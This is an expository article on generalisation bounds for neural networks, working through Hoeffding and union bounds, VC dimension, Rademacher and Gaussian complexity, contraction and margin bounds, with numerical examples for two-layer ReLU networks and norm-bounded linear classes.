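# Gaussian complexity, random labels and generalisation bounds for norm-bounded neural networks

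## Training error, test error and the idea of a generalisation bound

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than it did on its training data. Statistical learning theory, the field that produces these bounds, goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970. Its older bounds for neural networks depend on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and working networks have for decades had far more parameters than these bounds allow for. An alternative is to limit the size of the parameters, however many there are. The usual tools for this are Gaussian complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match pure noise, and the related Rademacher complexity.

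### The learning problem

Suppose the task is to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A picture is a list of $d$ numbers, the vector $x$, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x,y)$ describes which pictures turn up, how often, and with which label. Nobody knows $D$. What the learner has is a sample of $n$ pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, each an independent draw from $D$. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ puts a number on the mistake that a function $f$ makes on one pair: the zero-one loss is 1 if the sign of $f(x)$ differs from $y$ and 0 otherwise, while the squared loss is $(y-f(x))^2$. The training error $\widehat R(f)$ and the test error $R(f)$ are then

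$$\widehat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad R(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

where $\mathbb E$ stands for the average over fresh draws from $D$. The generalisation gap is $R(f)-\widehat R(f)$, so a positive gap means that the training error understates the test error. The vocabulary varies a good deal between authors. Many write "empirical risk" and "population risk" for the two errors, and "generalisation error" can mean either the test error or the gap.

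The usual way to estimate test error is to evaluate the trained model on examples held out from training. This works well but doesn't explain why the error is high or low. A generalisation bound uses only the training data, and it is interesting because it identifies a property of the model that keeps the gap between training and test error small.

The model for most of what follows is the two-layer ReLU network

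$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max\{0,z\}.$$

Each of the $m$ hidden neurons computes a weighted sum $\langle w_j,x\rangle$ of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. This replacement is called the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. The output is a weighted sum of the results, with second-layer weights $a_1,\dots,a_m$. The vectors $w_1,\dots,w_m$ are the rows of an $m\times d$ matrix $W$ of first-layer weights, and $m$ is the width. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, put a factor $1/m$ in front of the output sum, which changes only the scale of the $a_j$. Many versions also add an adjustable offset to every neuron and to the output, which gives $(d+2)m+1$ parameters (*Neural Network Approximation*, 2020). With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the total is 102,001.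 A network's function class is the set of all functions it can compute with the allowed weights.

Training searches for weights with low training error, and the standard method is gradient descent. It starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and computes the gradient, the direction in which the training error rises fastest. It then moves the weights a small step the opposite way, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla\widehat R(\theta_t)$, and repeats. The zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent uses the squared loss or another smooth substitute. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, is the version that theorists find easiest to analyse. Montanari and Urbani point out that the test error depends on the starting weights, the algorithm and when training stops, and that different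 algorithms can reach the same training error but different test errors.

A function interpolates the training data when it fits them exactly. If each label is a true signal plus a random disturbance, $y_i=g(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, an interpolating function fits every $\varepsilon_i$ along with the signal, although $\varepsilon_i$ carries no information about the next example. Statisticians long regarded interpolating noisy data as a mistake. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) quotes and disputes a standard textbook's warning that models with zero training error typically generalise poorly.

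A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to interpolate, often more than there are examples. Fitting $n$ examples with a linear function of $d$ inputs means solving $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns, and once $d$ exceeds $n$ there are in general infinitely many exact solutions. All of them have zero training error, but their test errors can range from very low to very high. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, in this linear problem, gradient descent from zero weights ends at the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. The corresponding rule for neural networks is much less clear. Wilson notes that large language models are in many cases not overparameterised.

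### Measuring the size of weights

"Size" has several meanings, and the differences between them matter more than one might expect. For a vector $v$, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of absolute values, $\|v\|_1=\sum_i|v_i|$, and the Euclidean norm is ordinary length, $\|v\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$. For a matrix, the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the Euclidean norm of all its entries laid out as one long vector. The spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Take a network with two neurons and two inputs:

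$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight vectors of the neurons are $(3,4)$ and $(0,5)$. Both have Euclidean norm 5, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 7 and 5, because for a given Euclidean norm the $\ell_1$ norm is larger when several entries are nonzero than when only one is. The Frobenius norm of $W$ is $\sqrt{9+16+25}=\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. The spectral norm is the length of the longest output $W$ gives for an input of length 1. The input $(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$ gives the longest output, $(15,15)/\sqrt{10}$, so the spectral norm is $\sqrt{45}\approx 6.71$.

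The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. The two are nearly equal for this small matrix, but they can differ greatly in a wide network. For example, the $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$. The term "norm-bounded" is therefore imprecise unless the norm is specified.

### One function, and a function picked from many

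Suppose somebody writes down a classifier $f$ before seeing any data. Its mistakes on the sample are independent events, each with probability $R(f)$, and the training error is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits the chance that such an average falls short of its expected value by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\Pr\big[R(f)-\widehat R(f)>\epsilon\big]\le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

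Set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)\le\widehat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. This term is the same whether $f$ has one weight or a billion, just as the margin of error of an opinion poll does not depend on how complicated the question was.

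Hoeffding's inequality may not apply when the function depends on the sample. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the stored label on every training input and the meaningless answer 17 on everything else. Its training error is zero, but its test error is 100% if inputs never repeat. Because $f$ was built from the sample to get every training label right, its outcomes on that sample are not independent trials with success rate $1-R(f)$, as the inequality assumes.

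Selecting a classifier for its low training error can make that error fall below the test error, even without memorisation. If 1,000 classifiers are fixed in advance, each answering every input by its own coin toss, and the labels are coin tosses too, then every classifier has a test error of exactly 50%. On 100 examples, though, the lowest training error among them will be about 34%, and the classifier that achieves it will still have a test error of 50%. On 10,000 examples the lowest training error will be about 48.4%, a gap of 1.6 points, whereas Hoeffding's bound for a single function allowed 1.2.

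The repair is to ask for a guarantee that covers all the candidates together. Let the class contain $k$ functions. For each one separately, the chance of a gap above $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (this is the union bound), so the chance that any of the $k$ functions has a gap above $\epsilon$ is at most $k\,e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving as before, one finds that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

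$$R(f)\le\widehat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln k+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is a uniform convergence bound. It holds for every function in the class at once, so it holds for whichever one any training procedure returns. Telgarsky calls the approach brute force because it may control far more than necessary.

For 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the numerator is $6.91+3.00=9.91$. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. This is reasonably close, for such a crude argument, to the 1.6 points that the coin-tossing classifiers produced. A million functions would raise the bound only to 2.9 points, because it depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Zhao shows that the bound can be much tighter if the chosen function makes no training mistakes. A function with test error $\epsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ examples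 with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$, and the same union bound then limits the test error to $(\ln k+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, which is about 0.1% here.

### Counting parameters

The weights of a network are real numbers, so its function class is infinite and $\ln k$ is not finite. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, though, a network with $p$ weights can compute at most $2^{32p}$ functions, and $\ln k$ is at most about $22.2\,p$. The resulting bound is valid, but with 10,000 examples the term under the root exceeds 1 once the network has more than roughly 900 weights. For the network with 102,001 parameters, the bound is that the test error exceeds the training error by at most 1,064 percentage points, which is uninformative because the difference cannot be more than 100.

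An error-rate bound above 100% is vacuous, because we already know that an error rate cannot exceed 100%. For other losses, *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) similarly defines a vacuous bound as one above the largest value that the loss can take.

Counting stored bit patterns is wasteful, since many settings of the weights label the sample identically. The classical remedy counts labellings. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning $+1$ and $-1$ to them, some function in the class produces exactly that assignment. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3; for linear classifiers on $d$ inputs it is $d+1$. The definition is useful because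 of what happens beyond that size. If the VC dimension is $V$, the class produces at most $n^V+1$ labellings of $n$ points, a tiny fraction of the $2^n$ conceivable ones once $n$ is much larger than $V$. An infinite class then behaves like a finite one, with $V\ln(n+1)$ in the role of $\ln k$. With the constants that Telgarsky gives, the gap is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(n+1)}{n}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

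A linear classifier on ten inputs has $V=11$. With 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees a gap between training and test error below about 0.33, which is loose but not vacuous. With the same number of examples and $V=136$, the first term of the bound alone reaches 1, so the bound is vacuous.

A network's VC dimension $V$ can be larger or smaller than its number of parameters. Zhao gives the example of the functions $\mathrm{sgn}(\sin(ax))$, which have a single parameter $a$ but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any pattern of signs on suitably placed points. A two-layer ReLU network on one input has $3m+1$ parameters but VC dimension only $m+1$, according to *Neural Network Approximation*. For standard architectures, however, the two numbers grow together. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise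 linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with $p$ weights in $L$ layers lies, up to constant factors, between $pL\log(p/L)$ and $pL\log p$.

Cleverer counting would not remove the trouble, because it does not come from slack in the proofs. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, report that a two-layer network of $k$ threshold neurons (neurons that output one of two values) on $d$ inputs has VC dimension at least $2\lfloor k/2\rfloor d$. A pair of ReLU neurons with offsets can imitate one threshold neuron on any finite set of points, so the network with 1,000 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs can shatter some set of 50,000 points. Let $D$ be the uniform distribution on those points, with any choice of labels, and draw 10,000 examples. Since the class shatters the whole set, it contains a function that is right on every point in the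 sample and wrong on the remaining points, which number at least 40,000. This function has a training error of 0 and a test error of at least 80%. Any uniform convergence bound for this class that is valid for every distribution must therefore allow a gap of 0.8.

Baum and Haussler proved a lower bound of the same kind that holds for every training algorithm. If an algorithm is given fewer than about $p/\epsilon$ examples, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error, then for some distribution its error will exceed $\epsilon$ a fixed fraction of the time. They drew from this the rule of thumb that 90% accuracy should take about ten examples per weight, and remarked that it seemed to work fairly well. For the network above, it would mean a million examples.

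Bartlett observed in 1996, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, that networks often succeed with considerably fewer examples than weights, despite the rule. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which concern the worst distribution and, in the shattering argument, also the worst function in the class. Photographs of cats are not a shattered set with adversarial labels, and gradient descent may never come near the function that is right on the sample and wrong everywhere else. A parameter count reflects neither fact. We would like a narrower class, small enough to give a useful bound but large enough to contain the networks that training finds.

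If a linear function's weight vector has Euclidean norm at most $M$ and every input has norm at most $B$, the gap between training and test error is at most of order $MB/\sqrt n$ for any loss that does not change too steeply. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, take this well-known result as their model because it does not depend on the dimension $d$, which is also the number of weights. A linear function with a million weights gets the same guarantee as one with ten if $M$, $B$ and $n$ are the same. Bartlett found similarly that two-layer networks have a useful error bound when the sum of the absolute weights at each neuron is limited, even if the number of neurons is unlimited and the VC dimension is infinite. These results suggest that a bound for neural networks could depend on the size of the weights instead of their number.

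## Gaussian and Rademacher complexity

A limit on the size of the weights still leaves infinitely many functions in the class, so we cannot count them and use $\ln k$. Gaussian and Rademacher complexity instead measure how well the class can match random noise. We assign a random number to each training input, find the function in the class whose values best match those numbers, and record how good the match is. If the class contains a good match for almost any noise, it also contains one for whatever is peculiar to a single sample, so low training error is weak evidence of low test error.

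### Definitions and conventions

Let $F$ be a function class and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the inputs in a sample. Draw independent standard Gaussian numbers $g_1,\dots,g_n$, with mean 0 and variance 1. The empirical Gaussian complexity of $F$ is

$$\widehat{\mathcal G}_n(F)=\mathbb E_g\,\sup_{f\in F}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i f(x_i).$$

The average product is large when $f$ has the same sign as the noise. The supremum is the largest value that any function in the class achieves, or the limit that the functions approach if none achieves it. The best function can change with the noise, and $\mathbb E_g$ averages over the noise while the inputs stay fixed. Replacing the Gaussian noise with random signs $s_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half, gives the empirical Rademacher complexity $\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n(F)$. Averaging over samples as well gives the expected complexities $\mathcal G_n(F)$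 and $\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)$, which depend on the distribution of the inputs but not on any one sample.

As an example with two inputs, let $f$ equal 1 on both, and let the class contain only $f$ and $-f$. The four sign patterns are equally likely. If the two signs agree, one of the functions matches them and the largest average product is 1. If they differ, the average product is 0 for both functions. The Rademacher complexity is therefore 1/2. It would be 1 if the class contained all four functions with values $\pm1$ on these inputs, and 0 if it contained only $f$.

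When every function has values $\pm1$, each product is 1 for a match and $-1$ for a mismatch, so the average product is one minus twice the error rate on the random signs. Empirical Rademacher complexity is then one minus twice the class's lowest error on random labels, averaged over draws of the labels. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) prove the same identity in terms of the zero-one loss in *Local Rademacher Complexities*. The 1,000 coin-tossing classifiers of the previous section had a lowest error of about 34% on 100 examples and 48.4% on 10,000, so their complexities are about 0.32 and 0.032.

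Definitions, and therefore constants, vary between authors. The standard reference, Bartlett and Mendelson's *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (2002), uses $2/n$ in place of $1/n$ and takes the absolute value of the sum before taking the supremum. The absolute value has the same effect as adding $-f$ to the class for every $f$, an equivalence that *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) uses to convert one version to the other. If the class already contains these negatives, as a two-layer network does when only the absolute values of its output weights are limited, the Bartlett–Mendelson complexity is exactly twice the one defined above. For other classes it is at least twice as large, so half of any upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the complexity defined above. For example, a single function with values $\pm1$ has complexity zero without the absolute value, but about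 $1.6/\sqrt n$ in the Bartlett–Mendelson convention.

### Why complexity bounds the generalisation gap

Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Write $z=(x,y)$ for an example, and let $\ell\circ F$ be the class of functions $h(z)=\ell(f(x),y)$, one for each $f$ in $F$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$R(f)\le\widehat R(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\ell\circ F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

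The proof concerns the largest gap in the class, $\Phi=\sup_{f\in F}\big(R(f)-\widehat R(f)\big)$, which is a random number because it depends on the sample. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent quantities. If changing the $i$-th quantity alone can change the function by at most $c_i$, the function exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2t^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$. Replacing one example changes every training error by at most $1/n$, and so it changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/n$. The sum of the $c_i^2$ is then $1/n$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

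$$\Phi\le\mathbb E\,\Phi+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.012, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single function. The function class affects the bound only through $\mathbb E\,\Phi$.

The test error in $\Phi$ depends on the unknown distribution $D$. To get rid of it, imagine a second sample $z'_1,\dots,z'_n$ from $D$, independent of the first. Nobody has to collect this "ghost" sample, which exists only in the proof. The test error of $f$ is the expected value of its error on the ghost sample, and therefore

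$$\mathbb E\,\Phi\le\mathbb E\,\sup_{h\in\ell\circ F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[h(z'_i)-h(z_i)\big].$$

The right-hand side is at least as large as the left, because it allows a different $h$ for each ghost sample, while the left-hand side uses the same $h$ for all of them.

Next come the random signs. Since $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging them does not alter the expected value, but it does reverse the sign of the $i$-th difference. We can toss a coin for every $i$ and exchange the pair on tails, which puts a random sign $s_i$ in front of each difference without changing the expectation. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so

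$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{h}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\big[h(z'_i)-h(z_i)\big]\le\mathbb E\,\sup_{h}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i h(z'_i)+\mathbb E\,\sup_{h}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(-s_i)h(z_i).$$

A random sign and its negative have the same distribution, so both terms on the right equal $\mathrm{Rad}_n(\ell\circ F)$, which completes the proof. The step from the gap to random signs is called symmetrisation. Probabilists used it long before Koltchinskii, Bartlett, Mendelson and others proposed Rademacher averages as a complexity measure for learning, around 2001.

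For classifiers with values $\pm1$, the zero-one loss equals $(1-yf(x))/2$. The constant 1/2 averages to zero when multiplied by the random signs, and $s_iy_i$ is also a random sign, so the loss class has half the complexity of $F$. The bound on the gap becomes $\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)$ plus the 0.012. For the coin-tossing classifiers, the largest gap on 10,000 examples was 1.6 percentage points and the complexity is 3.2 points, so symmetrisation makes the complexity term twice the actual gap.

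Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, give a matching lower bound for functions with values between 0 and 1 and with absolute values on both sides: the expected largest deviation in a class is at least $\tfrac12\mathrm{Rad}_n-\sqrt{\ln 2/(2n)}$. A uniform convergence bound for the same class therefore cannot be much smaller than the class's complexity, unless that complexity is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The function that training returns may have a much smaller deviation than the worst function in the class. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson count this among the shortcomings of the method and take the supremum only over functions with small error. This "local" complexity can give error bounds of order $(\ln n)/n$ in favourable cases, where the global version cannot do better than $1/\sqrt n$.

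The expected complexity depends on $D$, which we don't know, but a second use of McDiarmid's inequality lets us replace the expected complexity with the empirical complexity of the sample. The last term of the bound then grows to $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, or 0.041 in the running example. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, checked the argument from symmetrisation to the final bound by computer, using the proof language Lean. They had to spell out one subtlety, that a supremum over uncountably many functions need not be a random variable. They assume that the functions depend continuously on their parameters, so that a countable set of parameters gives the same supremum.

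### Rules for calculating complexity

Researchers usually work out the complexity of a neural network class by building the class up from simpler ones and tracking how each step changes the complexity, instead of working directly from the definition. Bartlett and Mendelson collected the rules for this. These rules hold for every fixed sample, so averaging over samples shows that they also hold for the expected complexities.

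A class is at most as complex as any class containing it, since its supremum runs over fewer functions. Multiplying every function by a constant $c$ multiplies the complexity by $|c|$; the sign of $c$ is irrelevant because the noise is symmetric. Adding one fixed function to every member of the class does not change the complexity, because the fixed function contributes the same amount to every member's sum and that amount averages to zero. In the Bartlett–Mendelson convention, however, this shift can increase the complexity by a term of order up to $1/\sqrt n$.

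Taking the convex hull of a class, which means adding all weighted averages of its functions (with nonnegative weights that sum to 1), also leaves the complexity unchanged. If a function is a weighted average of others, its average product with the noise is the same weighted average of theirs, which cannot exceed the largest of them. A two-layer network whose output weights have absolute values summing to 1 is a weighted average of neurons and negated neurons, so the complexity of the class of such networks does not grow with the number of neurons.

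Networks also apply a nonlinear function to the output of each neuron, and losses apply another. A function $\varphi$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $|\varphi(a)-\varphi(b)|\le L|a-b|$ for all $a$ and $b$. The contraction inequality, due to Ledoux and Talagrand, is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n(\varphi\circ F)\le L\,\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n(F).$$

The ReLU has Lipschitz constant $L=1$, so applying it cannot increase the complexity. The squared loss has $L=4$ if labels and predictions both lie between $-1$ and $1$.

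The proof replaces $\varphi$ one example at a time. Fix the signs of the first $n-1$ examples and write $u(f)$ for their part of the sum. Averaging over the two values of the last sign gives

$$\tfrac12\sup_{f}\big[u(f)+\varphi(f(x_n))\big]+\tfrac12\sup_{f'}\big[u(f')-\varphi(f'(x_n))\big]=\tfrac12\sup_{f,f'}\big[u(f)+u(f')+\varphi(f(x_n))-\varphi(f'(x_n))\big].$$

The difference of the last two terms is at most $L|f(x_n)-f'(x_n)|$. Exchanging $f$ and $f'$ does not change $u(f)+u(f')$, so we can assume $f(x_n)\ge f'(x_n)$ and drop the absolute value. This leaves the original expression with $Lf(x_n)$ in place of $\varphi(f(x_n))$. Repeating this for the other examples removes $\varphi$. The argument also works with a different $\varphi$ for each example, which we will need shortly. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, credits a simple proof to Meir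 and Zhang and extends the inequality to Lipschitz functions of several outputs, such as a classifier's scores for many categories. With absolute values in the definition, the inequality requires $\varphi(0)=0$ and has a factor $2L$.

The Gaussian version also has the constant $L$, but for a different reason. Applying $\varphi$ to two functions $f$ and $f'$ in the class can increase the typical distance between their sums $\sum_i g_if(x_i)$ and $\sum_i g_if'(x_i)$ by at most a factor of $L$. Comparison theorems for Gaussian variables then show that the expected supremum can also grow by at most a factor of $L$. *Higher degree sum-of-squares relaxations robust against oblivious outliers* (2022) states the result in this form. Bartlett and Mendelson's version had an extra factor of 2.

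### The margin bound for classifiers

Limiting the norm of a classifier's weights does not improve the bound for the zero-one loss. This loss depends only on the sign of $f(x)$, and dividing all the weights of a linear function by 1,000 does not change any sign. The class of signs is therefore equally complex whatever the limit on the weights.

The remedy is to ask for more than a correct sign. The margin of $f$ on an example is $yf(x)$, which is positive when the classification is correct and large when the output is far from the threshold. Choose a margin $\gamma>0$ and replace the zero-one loss with a ramp:

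$$\varphi_\gamma(t)=\begin{cases}1&t\le0\\1-t/\gamma&0<t\le\gamma\\0&t>\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The ramp loss $\varphi_\gamma(yf(x))$ is never less than the zero-one loss, so its expected value bounds the test error rate from above. On the training set, its average is at most the fraction of examples with margin below $\gamma$. Its steepest slope is $1/\gamma$. Contraction, with $\varphi_\gamma(y_i\,\cdot)$ as the function for the $i$-th example, gives a loss class of complexity at most $\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)/\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ therefore satisfies

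$$\Pr\big[yf(x)\le0\big]\le\frac{\#\{i:\,y_if(x_i)<\gamma\}}{n}+\frac2\gamma\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This time the bound uses the complexity of the real-valued functions, which shrinks with the weights. Dividing the weights by ten also divides the margins by ten, so the bound is tighter when the margins are large relative to the weights, not merely when the weights are small.

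Koltchinskii and Panchenko, in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, proved a version with $4/\gamma$ in place of $2/\gamma$. Bartlett and Mendelson's theorem has the same constant once converted. The extra factor of two comes from the absolute value. Stated with Gaussian complexity, the middle term of Koltchinskii and Panchenko's bound is $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\mathcal G_n(F)/\gamma$, or about $2.5\,\mathcal G_n(F)/\gamma$.

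The theorem as stated requires $\gamma$ to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Koltchinskii and Panchenko allow $\gamma$ to be chosen afterwards from a list $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ fixed in advance, but choosing the $k$-th entry adds $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ to the bound. With 10,000 examples, choosing the tenth entry adds 1.5 percentage points.

### Four classes worked out

If the class contains a single function $f$, the expected value of $\frac1n\sum_i g_if(x_i)$ is zero, because each $g_i$ has mean zero and $f$ does not depend on the noise. The complexity is therefore zero, and the generalisation bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality.

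*$N$ functions with values between $-1$ and 1.* Let $Z_f=\frac1n\sum_i s_if(x_i)$. For any $\lambda>0$, $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z_f}\le e^{\lambda^2/(2n)}$. The exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of the $N$ exponentials, so

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb E\max_f Z_f}\le\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda\max_f Z_f}\le N\,e^{\lambda^2/(2n)}.$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. Taking logarithms, dividing by $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda=\sqrt{2n\ln N}$ gives $\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n(F)\le\sqrt{2(\ln N)/n}$, which is Massart's lemma. The calculation is the same for Gaussian noise.

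For 1,000 functions and 10,000 examples, the bound on the complexity is 0.037, close to the 0.032 for the coin-tossing classifiers. The resulting bound on the gap is 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 from the union bound in the previous section. Complexity therefore gives a looser bound for a finite class, but it still works when $N$ is infinite.

*Linear functions.* Let $F$ contain the functions $\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|_2\le B$, and let every input have Euclidean norm at most $X$. (The previous section quoted the resulting bound on the gap, with $M$ and $B$ for these two limits.) The sum of products is $\langle w,\sum_i g_ix_i\rangle$, and the best $w$ has length $B$ and points in the direction of $\sum_i g_ix_i$. Hence

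$$\widehat{\mathcal G}_n(F)=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n g_ix_i\Big\|_2\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n g_ix_i\Big\|_2^2}=\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|_2^2}\le\frac{BX}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality holds because the average of a quantity never exceeds the root of its average square. Expanding the square produces terms $g_ig_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$, which average to zero unless $i=j$. Replacing each $g_i$ with a random sign leaves these averages unchanged, so the bound also holds for Rademacher complexity.

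If the inputs all have norm $X$ and are perpendicular to one another, the Rademacher complexity is exactly $BX/\sqrt n$. If they are all the same vector, which makes the problem one-dimensional, it is still about $0.80\,BX/\sqrt n$, so the number of dimensions the inputs span has little effect on the complexity.

If $B=10$, $X=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the complexity is at most 0.1. With a margin of $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the test error exceeds the fraction of training examples with margin below 1 by at most 21 percentage points. If that fraction is 3%, the bound on the test error is 24%. A million examples would reduce the maximum excess to 2.1 points. With 10,000 examples and $B=50$, the complexity term alone is 1, so the bound is vacuous.

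Limiting the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights gives a bound that depends on the dimension $d$, but only through its logarithm. The linear functions with $\|w\|_1\le B$ are the weighted averages of $2d$ functions, each of which is plus or minus $B$ times a single coordinate. If no coordinate of any input exceeds $X$ in absolute value, the convex-hull rule and the bound for finite classes give a complexity of at most $BX\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$. For $BX=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and a million weights, the bound is 0.054.

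If no input occurs twice, the class of all functions with values between $-1$ and 1 contains a function with $f(x_i)=s_i$ for every $i$. Each product $s_i f(x_i)$ is then 1, so the Rademacher complexity is 1. Under Gaussian noise, the best function has the value $+1$ or $-1$ at $x_i$ to match the sign of $g_i$. Each product is then $|g_i|$, and the Gaussian complexity is the mean of $|g_i|$, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. The bound on the zero-one gap is above 1 and therefore vacuous, as it should be, because the class contains a function that is correct on the sample and wrong everywhere else.

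### How the measures compare

The factor 0.80 also relates the two complexities in general. A standard Gaussian variable $g_i$ is a random sign times an independent magnitude $|g_i|$, whose mean is about 0.80. Replacing the magnitudes by their mean before taking the supremum cannot increase the result, so Gaussian complexity is at least about 0.80 times Rademacher complexity. Equivalently, $\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n\le\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\widehat{\mathcal G}_n\approx1.25\,\widehat{\mathcal G}_n$.

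In the other direction, Gaussian complexity is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2n)}$ times Rademacher complexity. This follows from contraction, with multiplication by $|g_i|$ as the function for the $i$-th example, because the largest of the $n$ magnitudes $|g_i|$ is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2n)}$. For 10,000 examples the factor is 4.5. Bartlett and Mendelson quoted a factor of order $\ln n$. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Bizeul, 2026) gives the sharper $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

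Some classes attain this order of growth. One example is the class of all functions whose absolute values on the sample sum to at most 1. A function in this class correlates best with the noise if it is nonzero only at an input where the noise is largest in magnitude. Random signs all have magnitude 1, so the Rademacher complexity is $1/n$. The largest of 10,000 Gaussian magnitudes is about 4, so for $n = 10{,}000$ the Gaussian complexity is about $4/n$. The two complexities are nearly equal for linear functions with bounded Euclidean norm.

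Rademacher complexity suits classification, where a random label is a random sign. Gaussian complexity arises directly in regression. Suppose the labels are $y_i=f^*(x_i)+g_i$ with $f^*$ in the class, and let $\hat f$ be the function in the class with the smallest squared training error. Because $\hat f$ fits the labels at least as well as $f^*$ does, expanding the squares gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)^2\le\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big).$$

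On average, the right-hand side is at most $2\,\widehat{\mathcal G}_n(F)$. So if a class can't match Gaussian noise well, such noise can do only limited harm to a least-squares fit. Montanari and Urbani also use Gaussian complexity for labels with Gaussian noise, to determine how large a network's weights must be before it can interpolate the noise.

The VC dimension is a whole number that depends only on the functions' signs and on the worst possible set of inputs, so unlike Gaussian and Rademacher complexity, it doesn't change with the sample or when the functions are rescaled. A class of VC dimension $V$ produces at most $(en/V)^V$ labellings of $n\ge V$ points, so the bound for finite classes gives $\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)\le\sqrt{2V\ln(en/V)/n}$. For the linear classifier on ten inputs, with $V=11$ and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.13 and the guaranteed gap is 0.14, compared with 0.33 using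 the classical constants.

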